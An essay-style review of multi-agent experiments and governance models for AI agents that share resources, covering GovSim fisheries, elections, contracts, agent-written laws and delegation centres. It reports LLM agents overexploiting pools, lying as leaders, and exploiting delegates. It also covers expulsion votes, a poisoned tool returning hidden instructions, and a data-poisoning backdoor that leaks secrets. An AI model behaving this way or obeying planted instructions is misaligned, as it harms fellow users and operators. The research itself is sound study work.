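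Models may recognise the problem from their training data. Overfishing is a textbook example of the tragedy of the commons, and GovSim's code and prompts have been public since 2024. An agent that recalls the lesson may conserve fish and still overload a server. This fits the finding that the fishery was the easiest of the three stories for both the 2024 models and Qwen3.5. Piatti and colleagues offer another explanation, that agents in the fishery have to track only one quantity, while the other stories have two, such as sheep and grass.

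Borah replaced "king" and "peasant" with neutral labels and found almost no change in two models. But Borah disguised only the roles, so the agents still knew they were sharing a pool that could run out.

Curvo and colleagues changed the scenario more thoroughly. Their agents shared a house and had to remove rubbish before it made the place unlivable, but the underlying mathematics was the same as in the fishery. Most models that had failed in the fishery, including GPT-4o-mini, lasted 12 months in the house. Some agents proposed taking turns, which none had done in the fishery. Curvo and colleagues suggest that the agents were avoiding a loss, or had absorbed the custom of rotating household chores. Translating the fishery prompts into Japanese changed the results little by comparison. A model's score in one scenario is therefore weak evidence of how it will do in another, even when the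 incentives are identical.

Tests usually give every agent the same model, which limits what we can conclude from a score. Five copies that all favour 10 tons will look like a community with a norm, although they have never had to settle a disagreement. Their success is little evidence of how agents from different developers would behave together, as adding a single GPT-4o-mini agent to the GPT-4-turbo group showed. Many of these tests also set the models to give their most likely answer every time, so five runs provide less independent evidence than five groups of people would.

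Finally, nobody loses anything when the simulated lake collapses, which could bias the results in either direction. An agent may be more generous because the fish are imaginary, or it may overfish because it is playing a fisherman who wants to get rich. A real agent's operator has customers and deadlines, and may rewrite the prompt of an agent that holds back too much. A better test would have a team of agents share a resource like one that Reid and colleagues describe, a daily pool of credits for an outside service. If the agents had paid work to finish, an operator would lose something with every credit its agent left for the others.

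## Central authority, private shares or self-government for AI agents

Language-model agents sometimes conserve a shared resource on their own, but their restraint depends on the prompt, the payoffs and the mix of models. Operators who can't rely on this restraint have three classic remedies. A central authority can force everyone to limit their use, somebody can divide the resource into private shares, or those who use the resource can make and enforce their own rules. Economists and political theorists developed all three for people, and researchers have begun to try them on groups of agents.

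### Three answers to the tragedy of the commons

The case for a ruler goes back to the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that people with no common power over them end up fighting, and that promises count for little unless somebody can enforce them. In the 1970s, several writers applied this argument to the environment. Ostrom (1990) quotes two of them in the first chapter of *Governing the Commons*. The political scientist William Ophuls concluded that people could escape the tragedy of the commons only through "the tragic necessity of Leviathan". Hardin wrote in 1978 that a crowded world needs a coercive force outside people's minds.

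Hardin's earlier essay, from 1968, was milder. He recommended coercion only with the agreement of most of the people affected, and he wanted ways to keep the officials who applied it honest. Those two conditions put his proposal closer to self-government than to Hobbes.

The economist Harold Demsetz made the case for private property in 1967. If many people hunt on the same land, each bears only part of the damage from overhunting, while a sole owner would bear all of it. The hunters could instead agree on limits, but each would have to bargain with all the others. Private rights also take effort to maintain, because owners must mark and defend what is theirs. Demsetz therefore expected such rights to appear where their benefits outweigh that effort.

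His main evidence came from the anthropologist Eleanor Leacock, who found that private land rights had developed in Labrador alongside the commercial fur trade, as Econlib recounts. Native Americans in the Southwest did not develop such rights. According to the summary in adambrown.info's *Demsetz*, this was because the grazing animals they hunted had little commercial value and the herds wandered too far for anyone to keep track of who owned which animals.

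Hardin's later encyclopedia entry, *Tragedy of the Commons*, describes satellite photographs from 1974 that showed a dark patch of 390 square miles in northern Africa. The patch was a fenced ranch whose owners grazed one-fifth of the land each year and rested the remainder. Outside the fence, where anyone could bring a herd, the ground was bare. Because the land outside had no rules, the photographs show that private ownership can do better than open access, but not that it does better than a well-run commons.

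Demsetz's comparison of savings and costs also applies to AI agents. A provider can count the tokens each agent uses at almost no cost, so a token budget is easy to divide. It would be much harder to divide the attention of Wikipedia's volunteers among the agents that edit its pages.

### An enforcer who makes mistakes

Ostrom thought that advocates of a ruler and advocates of private property both claimed too much. To examine the case for a ruler, she used a game in which two herders share a meadow. Each can graze either half the number of animals the meadow can feed or as many as he can sell at a profit. The table gives one herder's profit under three arrangements. In the last two, an outside authority fines a herder 2 units if it judges he has overgrazed.

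| What the herders do | No authority | Authority always right | Authority right 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 10 | 10 | 9.4 |
| He overgrazes, the other holds back | 11 | 9 | 9.6 |
| He holds back, the other overgrazes | −1 | −1 | −1.6 |
| Both overgraze | 0 | −2 | −1.4 |

Without an authority, a herder earns 1 unit more by overgrazing, whatever the other does, so both overgraze and earn nothing. If an authority fines overgrazers 2 units and never makes a mistake about who overgrazed, overgrazing earns a herder 1 unit less, so neither overgrazes and each earns 10.

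Now suppose that the authority judges each herder correctly with probability *y*. A herder who overgrazes pays 2*y* on average, and one who holds back pays 2(1 − *y*) because of mistaken fines. Holding back is the better choice only if the difference between the two is greater than the 1 unit gained by overgrazing:

2*y* − 2(1 − *y*) > 1, so *y* > 0.75.

At 70 per cent accuracy, both herders overgraze and lose 1.4 each, which is worse than having no authority.

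The threshold of 0.75 depends on the size of the fine. With a fine of *F*, the condition becomes *F*(2*y* − 1) > 1, which no fine can meet if the authority is right only 50 per cent of the time. An authority that is right 70 per cent of the time can deter overgrazing by raising the fine to 3, and each herder then earns 10 − 3 × 0.3 = 9.1 after mistaken fines. At 55 per cent accuracy, the fine must exceed 10, and mistaken fines take almost half the profit of herders who never overgraze.

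Ostrom's calculation also assumes that the authority is as likely to fine an innocent herder as to miss a guilty one. If it fines the guilty with probability *y* and the innocent with probability *x*, a fine of 2 works when *y* − *x* is more than one half. A server's log rarely shows requests that an agent did not send, so *x* may be close to zero. The server's owner would then need to catch only slightly more than half of all breaches. On the open web, where a crawler can use another company's name, *x* may be much higher.

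### A contract the herders write themselves

Ostrom's alternative is a contract that the herders negotiate before the season starts, setting how they will share the meadow and the cost of an enforcer. It binds them only if both agree. Each would veto an unequal division, so they settle on equal shares. If the enforcer charges *e* in total, each herder earns 10 − *e*/2, so the contract is worth signing as long as each herder's half of the fee is below 10. A herder who distrusts the terms can refuse and be no worse off. The herders can also compare enforcers and hire the cheapest.

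The comparison with the central authority is not quite even, because Ostrom assumed that the authority makes mistakes but the contract's enforcer never fails. An arbitrator who was right only 70 per cent of the time would need the same heavier fines. She replied that herders who use one meadow year after year know its capacity, watch one another and have a reason to report cheating. She also warned that the herders may misjudge the meadow's capacity or their enforcer may break his promise.

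The history of some village forests supports her point about knowledge. Governments in Thailand, Niger, Nepal and India nationalised forests that villages had managed for generations. Some then issued detailed rules but could not hire enough foresters, and paid those they hired so badly that many took bribes. Nationalisation turned forests with limited access into forests that anyone could use.

Ostrom's argument from local knowledge, that villagers know more about their forest than a distant ministry does, is stronger for deciding who should get server capacity than for catching those who take too much. The server's owner often knows more about its use than any of the agents' operators, because the owner sees every request and each operator sees only its own. But operators know better which jobs are urgent and how much harm a delay would do.

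### Leaders, appointed and elected

AgentElect, the framework in *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, adds leaders to the GovSim fishery. Groups of eight agents fished for up to six rounds, and the stock grew back by a random factor between 1 and 3. Some groups had no leader and some had the same leader throughout. In others, four candidates published plans before each round, and the remaining agents chose one by plurality vote. The winner's plan guided the discussion, but every agent still chose its own catch. Each leader had one of four characters, ranging from altruistic to competitive.

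Faulkner and colleagues, who built AgentElect, ran 640 simulations with GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Groups with elected leaders caught 55.4 per cent more fish in total and lasted 128.6 per cent longer than groups with no leader. They caught 16.7 per cent more and lasted 35.5 per cent longer than groups with appointed leaders. The table, which covers GPT-4o groups whose prompts encouraged honesty, shows why these averages should be read with care.

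| Leadership | Runs that lasted all six rounds | Average total catch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 118 |
| Appointed, average of four characters | 53% | 167 |
| Appointed, prosocial | 90% | 221 |
| Appointed, competitive | 0% | 101 |
| Elected, average of three sets of candidates | 63% | 179 |

Prosocial leaders appointed by the researchers did better than elected leaders, but elected leaders did better than the average appointee because voters avoided the worst candidates. Competitive candidates often got no votes. Elections therefore help protect a group that does not know what its leader will be like, but less so when few candidates are good and candidates may lie. When two candidates were individualistic, one was competitive and one was prosocial, half the groups survived under honest prompts but only a tenth did when the prompts allowed deception.

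The groups with elections also differed from the leaderless groups in ways other than having a leader. In an eight-agent group with elections, half the members were candidates with distinct personalities, and the altruistic and prosocial ones usually took less than their sustainable share. Leaderless groups contained only neutral agents and received no plan or harvest report. Some of the gain may therefore have come from restrained members and better information. The experiment also can't test Hobbes's remedy, because no leader could force anyone to fish less.

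### Rulers who take from the pool

Borah examined a different kind of power, using a game in which four agents draw on a $120 pool. In the equal version, they all draw at the same time. In the "boss" version, one agent moves last, after seeing what the others took, but has the same $30 limit. A "king" also moves last and may take everything that is left. In the final version, the king first announces the size of the pool and may lie about it.

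Compared with the equal game, the share of runs that lasted all 12 rounds across eleven models fell by 34.5 per cent under a boss, 72.7 per cent under a king and 87.3 per cent under a king who could lie. The boss's power to move last was enough to ruin some groups, such as GPT-4o-mini's, which survived every equal game but none with a boss.

Short-sightedness explains these collapses better than greed. If the three others each take the sustainable $15, $75 remains. A king who takes all of it earns $25 and ends the game, while one who takes $15 earns $20 in every round, or $240 over the year. A patient king would hold back until the last round and then empty the pool. In the surviving runs that Borah examined most closely, the GPT-4o and o3 kings did much the same, taking little in the early rounds and a large share only at the end.

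Borah's king can take from the pool but can't limit what others take, and his subjects can't talk, punish him or replace him. He is closer to a cloud company whose own agents run on the servers it rations than to the sovereign Hobbes or Ophuls had in mind, who restrains everyone else. The results suggest that whoever controls access to a pool should not also draw on it without a limit.

### Payments, mediators and reputations

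*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of making cooperation worthwhile for agents told to maximise their own points. It used four small games for two or three players, including the prisoner's dilemma.

- Repetition: the same players meet again, with an 80 per cent chance of another round each time.
- Reputation: partners change every round, but each agent sees its partner's record. In a fuller version, it also sees the records of the partner's earlier partners.
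- Mediation: an agent may hand its decision to a mediator, which can cooperate on its behalf only if the others have done the same.
- Contracts: players agree in advance on payments that depend on what each of them does.

The agents proposed the mediators and contracts themselves and voted on which to use. The next table gives the average score, where 0 means everyone defects and 1 means everyone cooperates. For the last column, the researchers simulated a population in which users switch to whichever models earn more.

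| Arrangement | Average score | Score after users switch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's record | 0.32 | not measured |
| Reputation, fuller record | 0.23 | not measured |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Contracts worked best in the mixed population, and the prisoner's dilemma shows why. Two cooperators earn 2 each and two defectors 1 each, while a lone defector earns 3 and its partner 0. Suppose both players agree that a lone defector will pay its partner 1.5. Cooperating then earns more than defecting, whatever the other player does. It earns 2 rather than 1.5 against a cooperator, and 1.5 rather than 1 against a defector.

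This contract resembles the herders' agreement, with *e* set to zero. The software carried out every payment without cost or error, so the experiment tested whether agents can write good contracts, not whether anyone can enforce them. Two or three players can also agree more easily than fifty. Tewolde and colleagues warn that the same tools could help agents collude at other people's expense, as two firms would by paying each other to keep output low.

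Mediation is between central rule and a contract. The mediator acts for every agent that delegates to it, but agents know the mediator's plan in advance and can choose not to delegate. GPT-4o and the small Qwen model often failed to delegate even when it was in their interest, which partly explains why mediation scored lower than contracts at first.

The weak results for reputation matter most for the open web, where agents meet many strangers. Agents cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the last round than with one that had no record. Publishing agents' records may therefore achieve little unless an agent's record also affects what it can get, for example by setting its quota.

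### Laws that agents write and vote on

Gregory Rehm's *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* introduces GovSim-SelfGovern, which comes closest to Ostrom's third principle, that users help change the rules. Five agents share a fishery for up to 12 rounds. Each needs 7 units of fish a round and must cover any shortfall from its savings. An agent that can't cover it starves and leaves the game for good.

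After each harvest, the agents discuss the situation and may propose laws written as Python code. A law can cap catches, impose penalties, move resources between agents and a common treasury, or expel a member. The software first tests each proposal on a copy of the game, and an agent may repair a faulty proposal up to twice. Voters then see a summary of the law and its immediate effects. If a majority approves the law, the software applies it in every later round.

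Rehm tested three versions of the lake. In the first, it could supply 50 units a round, well above the group's total need of 35. In the second, supply fell to 32.5 by the end, but the agents could cover the shortfall by saving some of the early surplus. In the third, supply fell to 28, enough for only four agents. Rehm ran eight models five times each under every condition, making 40 runs per row of the table. A run counted as a success if it lasted 12 rounds and nobody starved. Expelling a member did not count as starvation.

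| Lake | Arrangement | Runs that succeeded | Average members left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abundant | No laws | 52.5% | 3.12 |
| Abundant | Laws by majority vote | 75.0% | 3.98 |
| Tight | No laws | 5.0% | 0.53 |
| Tight | Laws by majority vote | 5.0% | 0.62 |
| Too small for five | No laws | 0.0% | 0.45 |
| Too small for five | Laws by majority vote | 2.5% | 0.45 |
| Too small for five | Majority vote, extended reasoning | 27.5% | 0.82 |
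| Too small for five | One agent enacts laws alone | 15.0% | 0.47 |
| Too small for five | Majority vote, treasury starts with 100 units | 27.5% | 1.40 |

With an abundant lake, only the run with lawmaking succeeded in 12 matched pairs, and only the run without it succeeded in three. The *p*-value is 0.035 for this comparison alone but 0.211 after correction for Rehm's six comparisons, so the benefit is promising but not yet established. The experiment found no clear benefit when fish were scarce. The only success under majority rule on the smallest lake came after the agents passed a law expelling four of the five members.

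Groups succeeded equally often with extended reasoning and with the treasury, but all 11 successes with extended reasoning involved expulsions. The averages imply that the surviving groups had about two members left at the end of those runs, although the lake could have fed four. With the treasury, ten of the 11 successful groups kept all five members. A reserve of 100 units could cover a shortage of 7 a round for 14 rounds, which removed most of the problem that the laws had to solve, though the agents still had to pass a law to share it out. Spare capacity would serve the same purpose for agents on a server.

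The dictator's results are weak evidence about dictatorship in general. Dictators could pass any valid law without a vote, yet they enacted an average of 3.27 laws per run, compared with 3.73 under majority rule and 10.62 with extended reasoning. A dictator that reasoned for longer might have done better. The difference between 2.5 and 15.0 per cent could also be due to chance (*p* = 0.062).

### How the ballot changes the vote

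Rehm traces many of the failures to the voting. Agents passed 35.4 per cent of proposed catch limits but only 1.6 per cent of proposals that would immediately expel a named member. Some rejections were reasonable. On the smallest lake, 91 of the 118 proposals that named members to expel would have removed at least two, when removing one early enough could have been sufficient.

To find out what influenced the voters, Rehm took a real law from one run and varied when it would expel an agent. The law received 8.3 per cent of votes when the ballot named an agent that would leave at once, and 54.7 per cent when the expulsion would happen only in a later crisis, so that the ballot named nobody. Two-thirds of the voters who saw the later version mentioned the expulsion in their reasons, so most of them had noticed it.

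Adding a single sentence had an even larger effect. On the smallest lake, agents reminded of their duty to the community accepted their own expulsion 91 per cent of the time, compared with 2.5 per cent of the time for agents told to act in their own interest. A note that expulsion required a documented violation and a prior warning lowered support for expelling another agent by 28 percentage points, while a note that the expelled agent would not survive lowered it by only 10.

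A group of agents can therefore vote on every law and still have little control over the outcome if someone else writes the summaries and instructions. Operators who want agents to really govern themselves would need to give them a say in the ballot's wording as well as a vote.

### Budgets and auctions for agents

Private shares have the least experimental support of the three options. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose a market in which every user receives the same amount of a special currency. Their agents then bid with it for processor time, data and priority in queues. The proposal draws on the philosopher Ronald Dworkin's envy test, under which a division is fair if nobody would prefer another person's bundle to their own.

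Suppose two operators have 100 credits each to spend on ten daytime hours and ten night hours of a processor. Bidding settles at 12.5 credits for a daytime hour and 7.5 for a night hour. The first operator has customers waiting and buys eight daytime hours. The second buys two daytime hours and all ten night hours. Both bundles cost 100 credits, so each operator could have bought the other's and chose not to. If one had started with 200 credits, the other might well have envied its bundle.

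Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that equal budgets do not guarantee equal outcomes. More capable agents may bid better or get more work out of the same hour, and people without agents are not represented in the bidding. Fast automated trading can also go wrong before anyone can intervene, as in the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010. A separate currency would partly shield the wider economy from such a crash. The budgets are also vulnerable to the Sybil problem.

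An auction also doesn't conserve a stock by itself, because bidders could buy all the fish in a lake. A tradable quota avoids this by capping the total catch before agents trade shares of it. In a full GovSim lake, each of the five agents could receive the right to catch 10 tons. If one agent needs only 6, it can sell the rest, and the total allowed catch stays at 50 tons.

Tests of tradable quotas among language-model agents are hard to find. In CoopEval, agents used contracts with payments sensibly in small games, but those games have no stock that can run out. Neither did Abognah and Basir's spectrum market, where language models had mixed results as traders. Charging crawlers for each page creates a kind of market but doesn't limit total use. A useful test would give GovSim agents tradable rights under a fixed cap and compare them with agents that have the same cap but can't trade.

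### When each option fits

A central authority suits a pool that one organisation owns and can monitor accurately, such as a company's own cluster. It can also act faster than a group can vote. It is less suitable when it competes with its users for the resource, or when users cannot leave or replace it.

Private shares work best where units are easy to count and some users need them far more urgently than others. Token budgets and processor hours meet both conditions. Radio spectrum meets them less well because a transmitter can interfere with a channel that someone else has paid for. Ostrom pointed out that when rain falls on a different part of a meadow each year, fencing the meadow in half could leave one herder with too little grass and the other with more than he needs. Agents whose workloads rise and fall unpredictably would face the same risk.

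Self-government makes most sense when independent operators share a pool that none of them owns and are few enough to reach agreement. They should agree early, because GovSim-SelfGovern's agents gained from making laws only while fish were plentiful. Those agents were also much more willing to accept a rule for a future crisis than one that immediately named a victim. Operators could therefore decide, while capacity is ample, whose jobs will wait when it runs short. They would need to read such a rule closely, because the same willingness could lead them to accept a harmful one.

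Most lasting arrangements combine these options because each depends on the others. A market needs somebody to set the cap and enforce sales, a contract needs an enforcer, and a ruler needs information that only users have. Different parties can also hold different parts of ownership, which *Private and Common Property Rights* divides into the rights to enter a resource, take units from it, manage it, exclude others and sell these rights. For example, a cloud company could keep the right to exclude customers, let the agents' operators manage the queue by vote, and allow each agent to sell time it doesn't need.

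The fishery at Alanya, where boats draw lots for fishing spots and rotate daily, combines self-government with support from public authorities. National law gave cooperatives authority over local arrangements. The fishers spent ten years working out a map of the spots, and each September they deposit the signed list with the mayor and the local police. They enforce it themselves. A fisher whose turn it is at a good spot arrives early and notices anyone who has taken it, and the fishers settle the few disputes at the local coffeehouse. Ostrom doubted that officials could have drawn the map without fishing there themselves, but the officials' acceptance of the list gave the fishers' rules more legitimacy.

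## Nested polycentric authority and central safety control

The fishers at Alanya run their own rota, but the mayor and the police accept their list, so two levels of authority support the same rules. AI agents usually come under more levels, since an agent's operator, the platform it uses, the bodies that write its protocols and one or more governments can all make rules for it. Supporters of polycentric governance consider this overlap useful because each body can handle the problems it understands best. Supporters of central control reply that some harms spread so far that one careless body could endanger everyone.

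### What makes a system polycentric

When Vincent Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren wrote about American cities in 1961, reformers wanted to merge the many governments of each metropolitan area into one. The three argued against this because public services differ too much in scale. Pasadena was too small to control its smog, so county districts and increasingly the state took over the job. But a playground matters mainly to one neighbourhood, so a city of three million people does not need to vote on it.

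The best size of organization for producing a service may also differ from the best size for making decisions about it. From 1954, new Californian cities could buy policing from Los Angeles County by the patrol car, and each city decided how much to buy. Similarly, small operators could buy monitoring from one large firm and still set their own quotas.

Vincent Ostrom (1972), in *Polycentricity*, restated that such a system works efficiently only if its governments match the scale of the effects they deal with, cooperate where they all gain, and have some way to settle their conflicts. He also conceded that the 1961 paper had seriously neglected the general rules within which the centres operate. Aligica and Tarko, in another article called *Polycentricity*, make such overarching rules part of the definition, with the centres holding limited, independent powers under them. In a centralised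 system, by contrast, one body has the final say over making, enforcing and changing the law.

Having many centres therefore does not make a system polycentric. A thousand websites with different crawler policies and no way to settle disputes between them are fragmented.

Small units also need protection from larger ones to keep their right to organise. After Los Angeles built its first long aqueduct, it used the water to force neighbouring areas to merge with the city. The neighbours' opposition grew until new projects needed their consent, and the region's cities later formed a joint water district instead. A cloud company has similar power if it offers scarce capacity only to operators who accept all its rules.

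### Layers of authority over agents

| Layer | What it can settle | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Its own agents' tasks, permissions and budgets | It does not control the agents that its own agents meet |
| Platform | Who may connect, quotas and penalties | It sees only what happens on its own service |
| Protocol or standards body | How agents identify themselves and exchange messages | Adoption is usually voluntary |
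| State | Legal duties, fines and bans | Agents, servers and operators may be abroad |
| International body | Minimum rules for many states | States have to agree to the rules and enforce them |

Reid and colleagues sort deployments into their three tiers by the minimum governance that any two interacting agents share. An agent can pass through all three in one job. Suppose a firm's purchasing agent asks the firm's budget agent for money, buys from a seller's agent in an online marketplace, and uses a tool from a public directory to compare prices. The firm can trust the budget agent because it runs that agent. The marketplace vouches for the seller's agent, but nobody vouches for the tool, so the purchasing agent has to verify it or treat it as hostile.

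On the open internet, no body has the authority to issue identities to all agents or to shut an agent down across every platform. Reid and colleagues think that polycentric governance could still provide a minimum if participants voluntarily adopt common standards. So far, the open internet only partly meets Vincent Ostrom's conditions for a polycentric system. It has many centres of authority, but they share few enforceable rules and have no common court for disputes between agents.

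Current standards efforts partly fill the gap. Web Bot Auth would let operators sign their agents' requests but would not require it. Reid and colleagues also list official guidance from 2026, including a framework for AI agents from Singapore's technology regulator and advice from Australia's signals intelligence agency and its foreign partners. A project at MIT is building a registry that combines reputation records from many institutions, but agents supply the reports about one another, so a group of them could inflate its own scores. On Moltbook, a social network for agents, security researchers could identify only about 17,000 people behind more than 1.5 million agents.

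The international layer is the least developed. Komaitis and Chowdhury want the people who govern the internet and those who govern AI to work together. According to a Chinese summary, 虎嗅网's *从管模型到管行为* (2026), Signé and Yee Amezaga's *Shaping global governance of AI agents* discusses international standards that could make it cheaper to comply with several countries' laws. The summary describes these standards as immature and suggests writing the relevant jurisdiction into each agent's permissions. It is also unclear who should lead. In September 2026 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace held an event, *Global Guardrails for Agentic AI*, on whether the UN or anyone else could provide such guardrails.

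### The Delegation Dilemma

A layer of authority helps the agents beneath it only if whoever runs it has a reason not to exploit them. *The Delegation Dilemma* (Mukhopadhyay, Filos-Ratsikas and Danassis, 2026) models one such reason, the fear of losing members.

In their game, each agent either stays independent or hands its decisions to another agent, called a centre. A group of *m* agents, including its centre, splits a fixed fee κ equally each round. The fee could stand for shared servers, administration or monitoring. An agent that delegates also loses ℓ for giving up control, and its centre can exploit it by taking *d* from it each round. Membership stays fixed for an epoch of *L* rounds, after which agents may leave, join another centre or volunteer to start their own. After every round, the game continues with probability δ.

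Sharing the fee sets a minimum group size. An independent agent pays κ, while a member pays κ/*m*, so delegating to an honest centre is worthwhile only if

κ − κ/*m* ≥ ℓ.

With κ = 1 and ℓ = 0.6, a group of two saves each member 0.5, which is too little. A group of three saves each member 0.67, so the minimum group size is three.

The threat of exit sets a maximum. When a delegate leaves, the centre's share of the fee rises from κ/*m* to κ/(*m* − 1), an increase of κ/(*m*(*m* − 1)). This is 1/6 in a group of three but only 1/90 in a group of ten, so a large group's centre barely notices one departure. If α is the probability that exploiting a delegate makes it leave for good, the centre does better by being honest when

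αδ<sup>*L*</sup>κ/(*m*(*m* − 1)) ≥ *d*(1 − δ<sup>*L*</sup>).

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues set *d* = 0.4, δ = 0.99, *L* = 5 and α = 1. With these values, the centre gains about 1.96 by exploiting one delegate for an epoch, allowing for the chance that the game ends early. Losing that delegate for good reduces its payoff by about 2.26 in a group of seven but only 1.70 in a group of eight, so the maximum group size is seven.

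Placing all 30 agents in groups of three to seven requires between five centres (30/7, rounded up) and ten (30/3). A single centre for everyone would save the most in fees, but losing any one member would not threaten it.

The maximum depends heavily on how easily members can detect abuse and leave. If exploitation leads to departure only half the time, the maximum falls to five, and 30 agents need at least six centres. If an epoch lasts 20 rounds instead of five, the maximum falls to three. An operator joining a platform should therefore want a short contract and a clear record of how the platform treats it.

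Mukhopadhyay and colleagues cite a related experiment with Chilean fishers. When monitoring was cheap, the fishers often formed one group that included everybody. Without monitoring, they formed many more groups, which were much smaller.

### Thirty agents choose their centres

The formulas show which group sizes are compatible with honest centres, but not whether agents will form such groups. To test this, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues ran ten simulations of 20 epochs, each with 30 agents on GPT-6 Luna, the smaller of the two models they used. They told every agent to maximise its own payoff over the whole game, but not when the game would end. Five simulations started with one centre and all the other agents as its delegates, and the other five started with all the agents independent. An exploited delegate always had to leave at the end of the epoch, but it might later get the chance to return.

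The researchers counted an epoch as polycentric if at least two groups had between three and seven members. By this measure, 117 of the 200 epochs were polycentric, and every simulation had some polycentric epochs.

| Outcome | Started with one centre | Started independent |
|---|---|---|
| Polycentric epochs | 55 of 100 | 62 of 100 |
| Agents' time spent in groups of three to seven | 24.6% | 29.2% |
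| Delegates' time under exploitation, after the first epoch | 52.9% | 42.2% |
| Centres' share of the total gain from delegation | 104.4% | 91.9% |

The count of polycentric epochs overstates how healthy the system was. Two groups of three were enough for an epoch to count as polycentric, even if the other 24 agents were independent or in one large group. Agents spent less than a third of their time in groups of the right size, and some groups grew to 14 members. Big groups attracted members by charging low fees, but their centres then exploited those members. The members left, and new groups formed.

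The last row of the table compares everyone's payoff with what they would have earned alone. When agents started independent, centres took nearly all the gain. When all agents started under one centre, the centres' gain exceeded the total gain, so the delegates were collectively worse off than if they had never delegated.

Exit failed to protect delegates mainly because centres could replace them. The formula for the maximum assumes that a lost member is never replaced. If the centre instead finds a replacement after one epoch, its loss when a delegate leaves a group of three falls from about 15.8 to 0.78, well below the 1.96 it gains by exploiting the delegate. No group large enough to be worth joining would then have an honest centre. Users of the CBRS administrators face the opposite problem, because their threat to leave weakens when few rival administrators remain.

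Mukhopadhyay and colleagues then gave a more capable model, GPT-6 Sol, the same decisions that Luna agents had faced, with the same history. Sol's answers did not affect the simulations, so they show how Sol would have acted in Luna's society but not what a society of Sol agents would look like.

| Decision | Luna | Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteer to become a centre | 96.5% | 99.2% |
| Exploit another delegate, any group size | 31.8% | 41.8% |
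| Exploit another delegate, groups of three to seven | 20.8% | 31.5% |
| Exploit another delegate, groups larger than seven | 28.0% | 44.0% |

Both models exploited more often in groups above the maximum than in groups of three to seven, as the theory predicts. But Luna's overall rate was higher than its rate in either range, so its centres must have exploited even more often in groups of two. A delegate in a group of two gains nothing by staying, so the centre may have had little reason not to exploit.

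The models also gave different reasons in cases where Sol exploited and Luna did not. Luna mostly wrote about the higher fees that would follow a departure, while Sol mostly wrote that other agents would soon fill the place. These explanations may not reveal what caused the decisions, but Sol was often right in this game that the place would soon be filled. More capable centres may therefore be harder to restrain through exit alone. Members of a real commons could also leave together, publish a centre's record or vote it out, as agents did with poor leaders in the fishery elections.

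### How several centres can fail

Adding centres can make a system safer or more dangerous, depending on how many must fail before someone is harmed. Suppose there are *k* centres, each lets a particular harmful action through with probability *p*, and their failures are independent.

Sometimes an action must get past every centre. An agent that tries to send customer records to a stranger may face checks by its operator, its platform and the network that carries the data. If all *k* checks must fail, the risk is

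*p*<sup>*k*</sup>.

In other cases, one lax centre is enough. A criminal who wants to run a harmful agent needs only one platform that will host it. The risk is then

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>.

With *p* = 0.1 and *k* = 5, the first formula gives 0.1<sup>5</sup>, or one in 100,000, and the second gives 1 − 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or about 41 per cent. The same five centres are therefore 10,000 times safer than a single centre in the first case and about four times as dangerous in the second.

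These results change if all five centres run their checks on the same model and fail on the same inputs.

| When harm gets through | One centre | Five independent centres | Five centres that always fail together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only if every centre fails | 10% | 0.001% | 10% |
| If any centre fails | 10% | 41% | 10% |

Five identical checks provide no more protection than one, and even a small overlap removes most of the benefit of having five. Suppose each centre fails one time in ten, and the centres behave identically in one case out of ten and independently in the rest. The risk that all five fail is then 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.00001, or about 1 per cent, which is a thousand times higher than with full independence. Shared behaviour makes it less likely that at least one centre fails, but when the shared behaviour fails, all five centres fail together.

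Mukhopadhyay and colleagues also distinguish formal independence from real diversity of behaviour. Their experiment did not test whether centres running the same model make the same mistakes. But the models Luna and Sol agreed on whether to exploit in 65.7 per cent of cases, compared with about 53 per cent expected by chance given how often each exploited. Identical agents also crowded onto one server without communicating. Reid and colleagues warn that nobody can tell how many agents on the open internet rely on the same model.

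Redundant checks also block more legitimate requests. If five independent layers each wrongly refuse 5 per cent of legitimate requests, together they refuse about 23 per cent (1 − 0.95<sup>5</sup>). Extra layers make sense for a large transfer of private data, but not for every page an agent reads.

### The case for central control

Speed is one argument for a central authority. Reid and colleagues describe a hypothetical tool in a public registry that an attacker has altered to return hidden instructions. Agents at dozens of unrelated organisations could be following those instructions within hours. The registry could withdraw the tool for everyone at once, whereas organisations acting alone would each have to discover the problem. But a central body is fast only if it can act automatically, because an alert operator would respond sooner than a committee that meets next week.

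Irreversible harm is a stronger reason for central safety control. The communities Elinor Ostrom studied could learn from a bad season, but an organisation cannot recall stolen records. Reid and colleagues cite research in which attackers planted a hidden behaviour in a model by corrupting a small part of its training data. The behaviour survived later training and leaked confidential information with more than 80 per cent success. A developer that releases such a model passes the flaw to everyone who builds on it.

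A common minimum can also protect those who behave well from losing to those who don't. In *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* (2026), Bariach and Harry Law imagine a fleet of 100 fishing boats that receives a warning about whales. Ninety turn back, and the ten that ignore the warning bring home a catch. Next time, more captains will be tempted to keep fishing. Vincent Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren saw the same problem in pollution control. A town that makes its factories pay for cleaner air may lose business to a town that doesn't, so each town excuses its inaction by pointing to the others.

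All three arguments apply best to problems larger than a village commons. Stern (2011), in *Design principles for global commons*, compared the resources Elinor Ostrom studied with global ones, such as the climate.

| Feature | Local commons | Global commons |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Tens to thousands | Millions to billions |
| Damage | Mostly a result of deliberate use | Often a side effect that users don't notice |
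| Who suffers | Mainly the users themselves | Often people elsewhere or in later generations |
| Culture and institutions | Mostly shared | Very mixed |
| Learning from mistakes | Good, because the resource can recover | Limited, because there may be no second chance |

Agents that share one firm's server resemble users of a local commons, while agents on the open internet resemble users of a global one, because their operators often don't bear the damage. Stern concluded that six of the eight principles apply to global commons, that fitting rules to local conditions may apply, and that clear boundaries do not. Several of the six need changes. For example, the people who suffer the damage should help make the rules, not just those who use the resource. Monitors must also be independent of the largest users, who have a reason to under-report.

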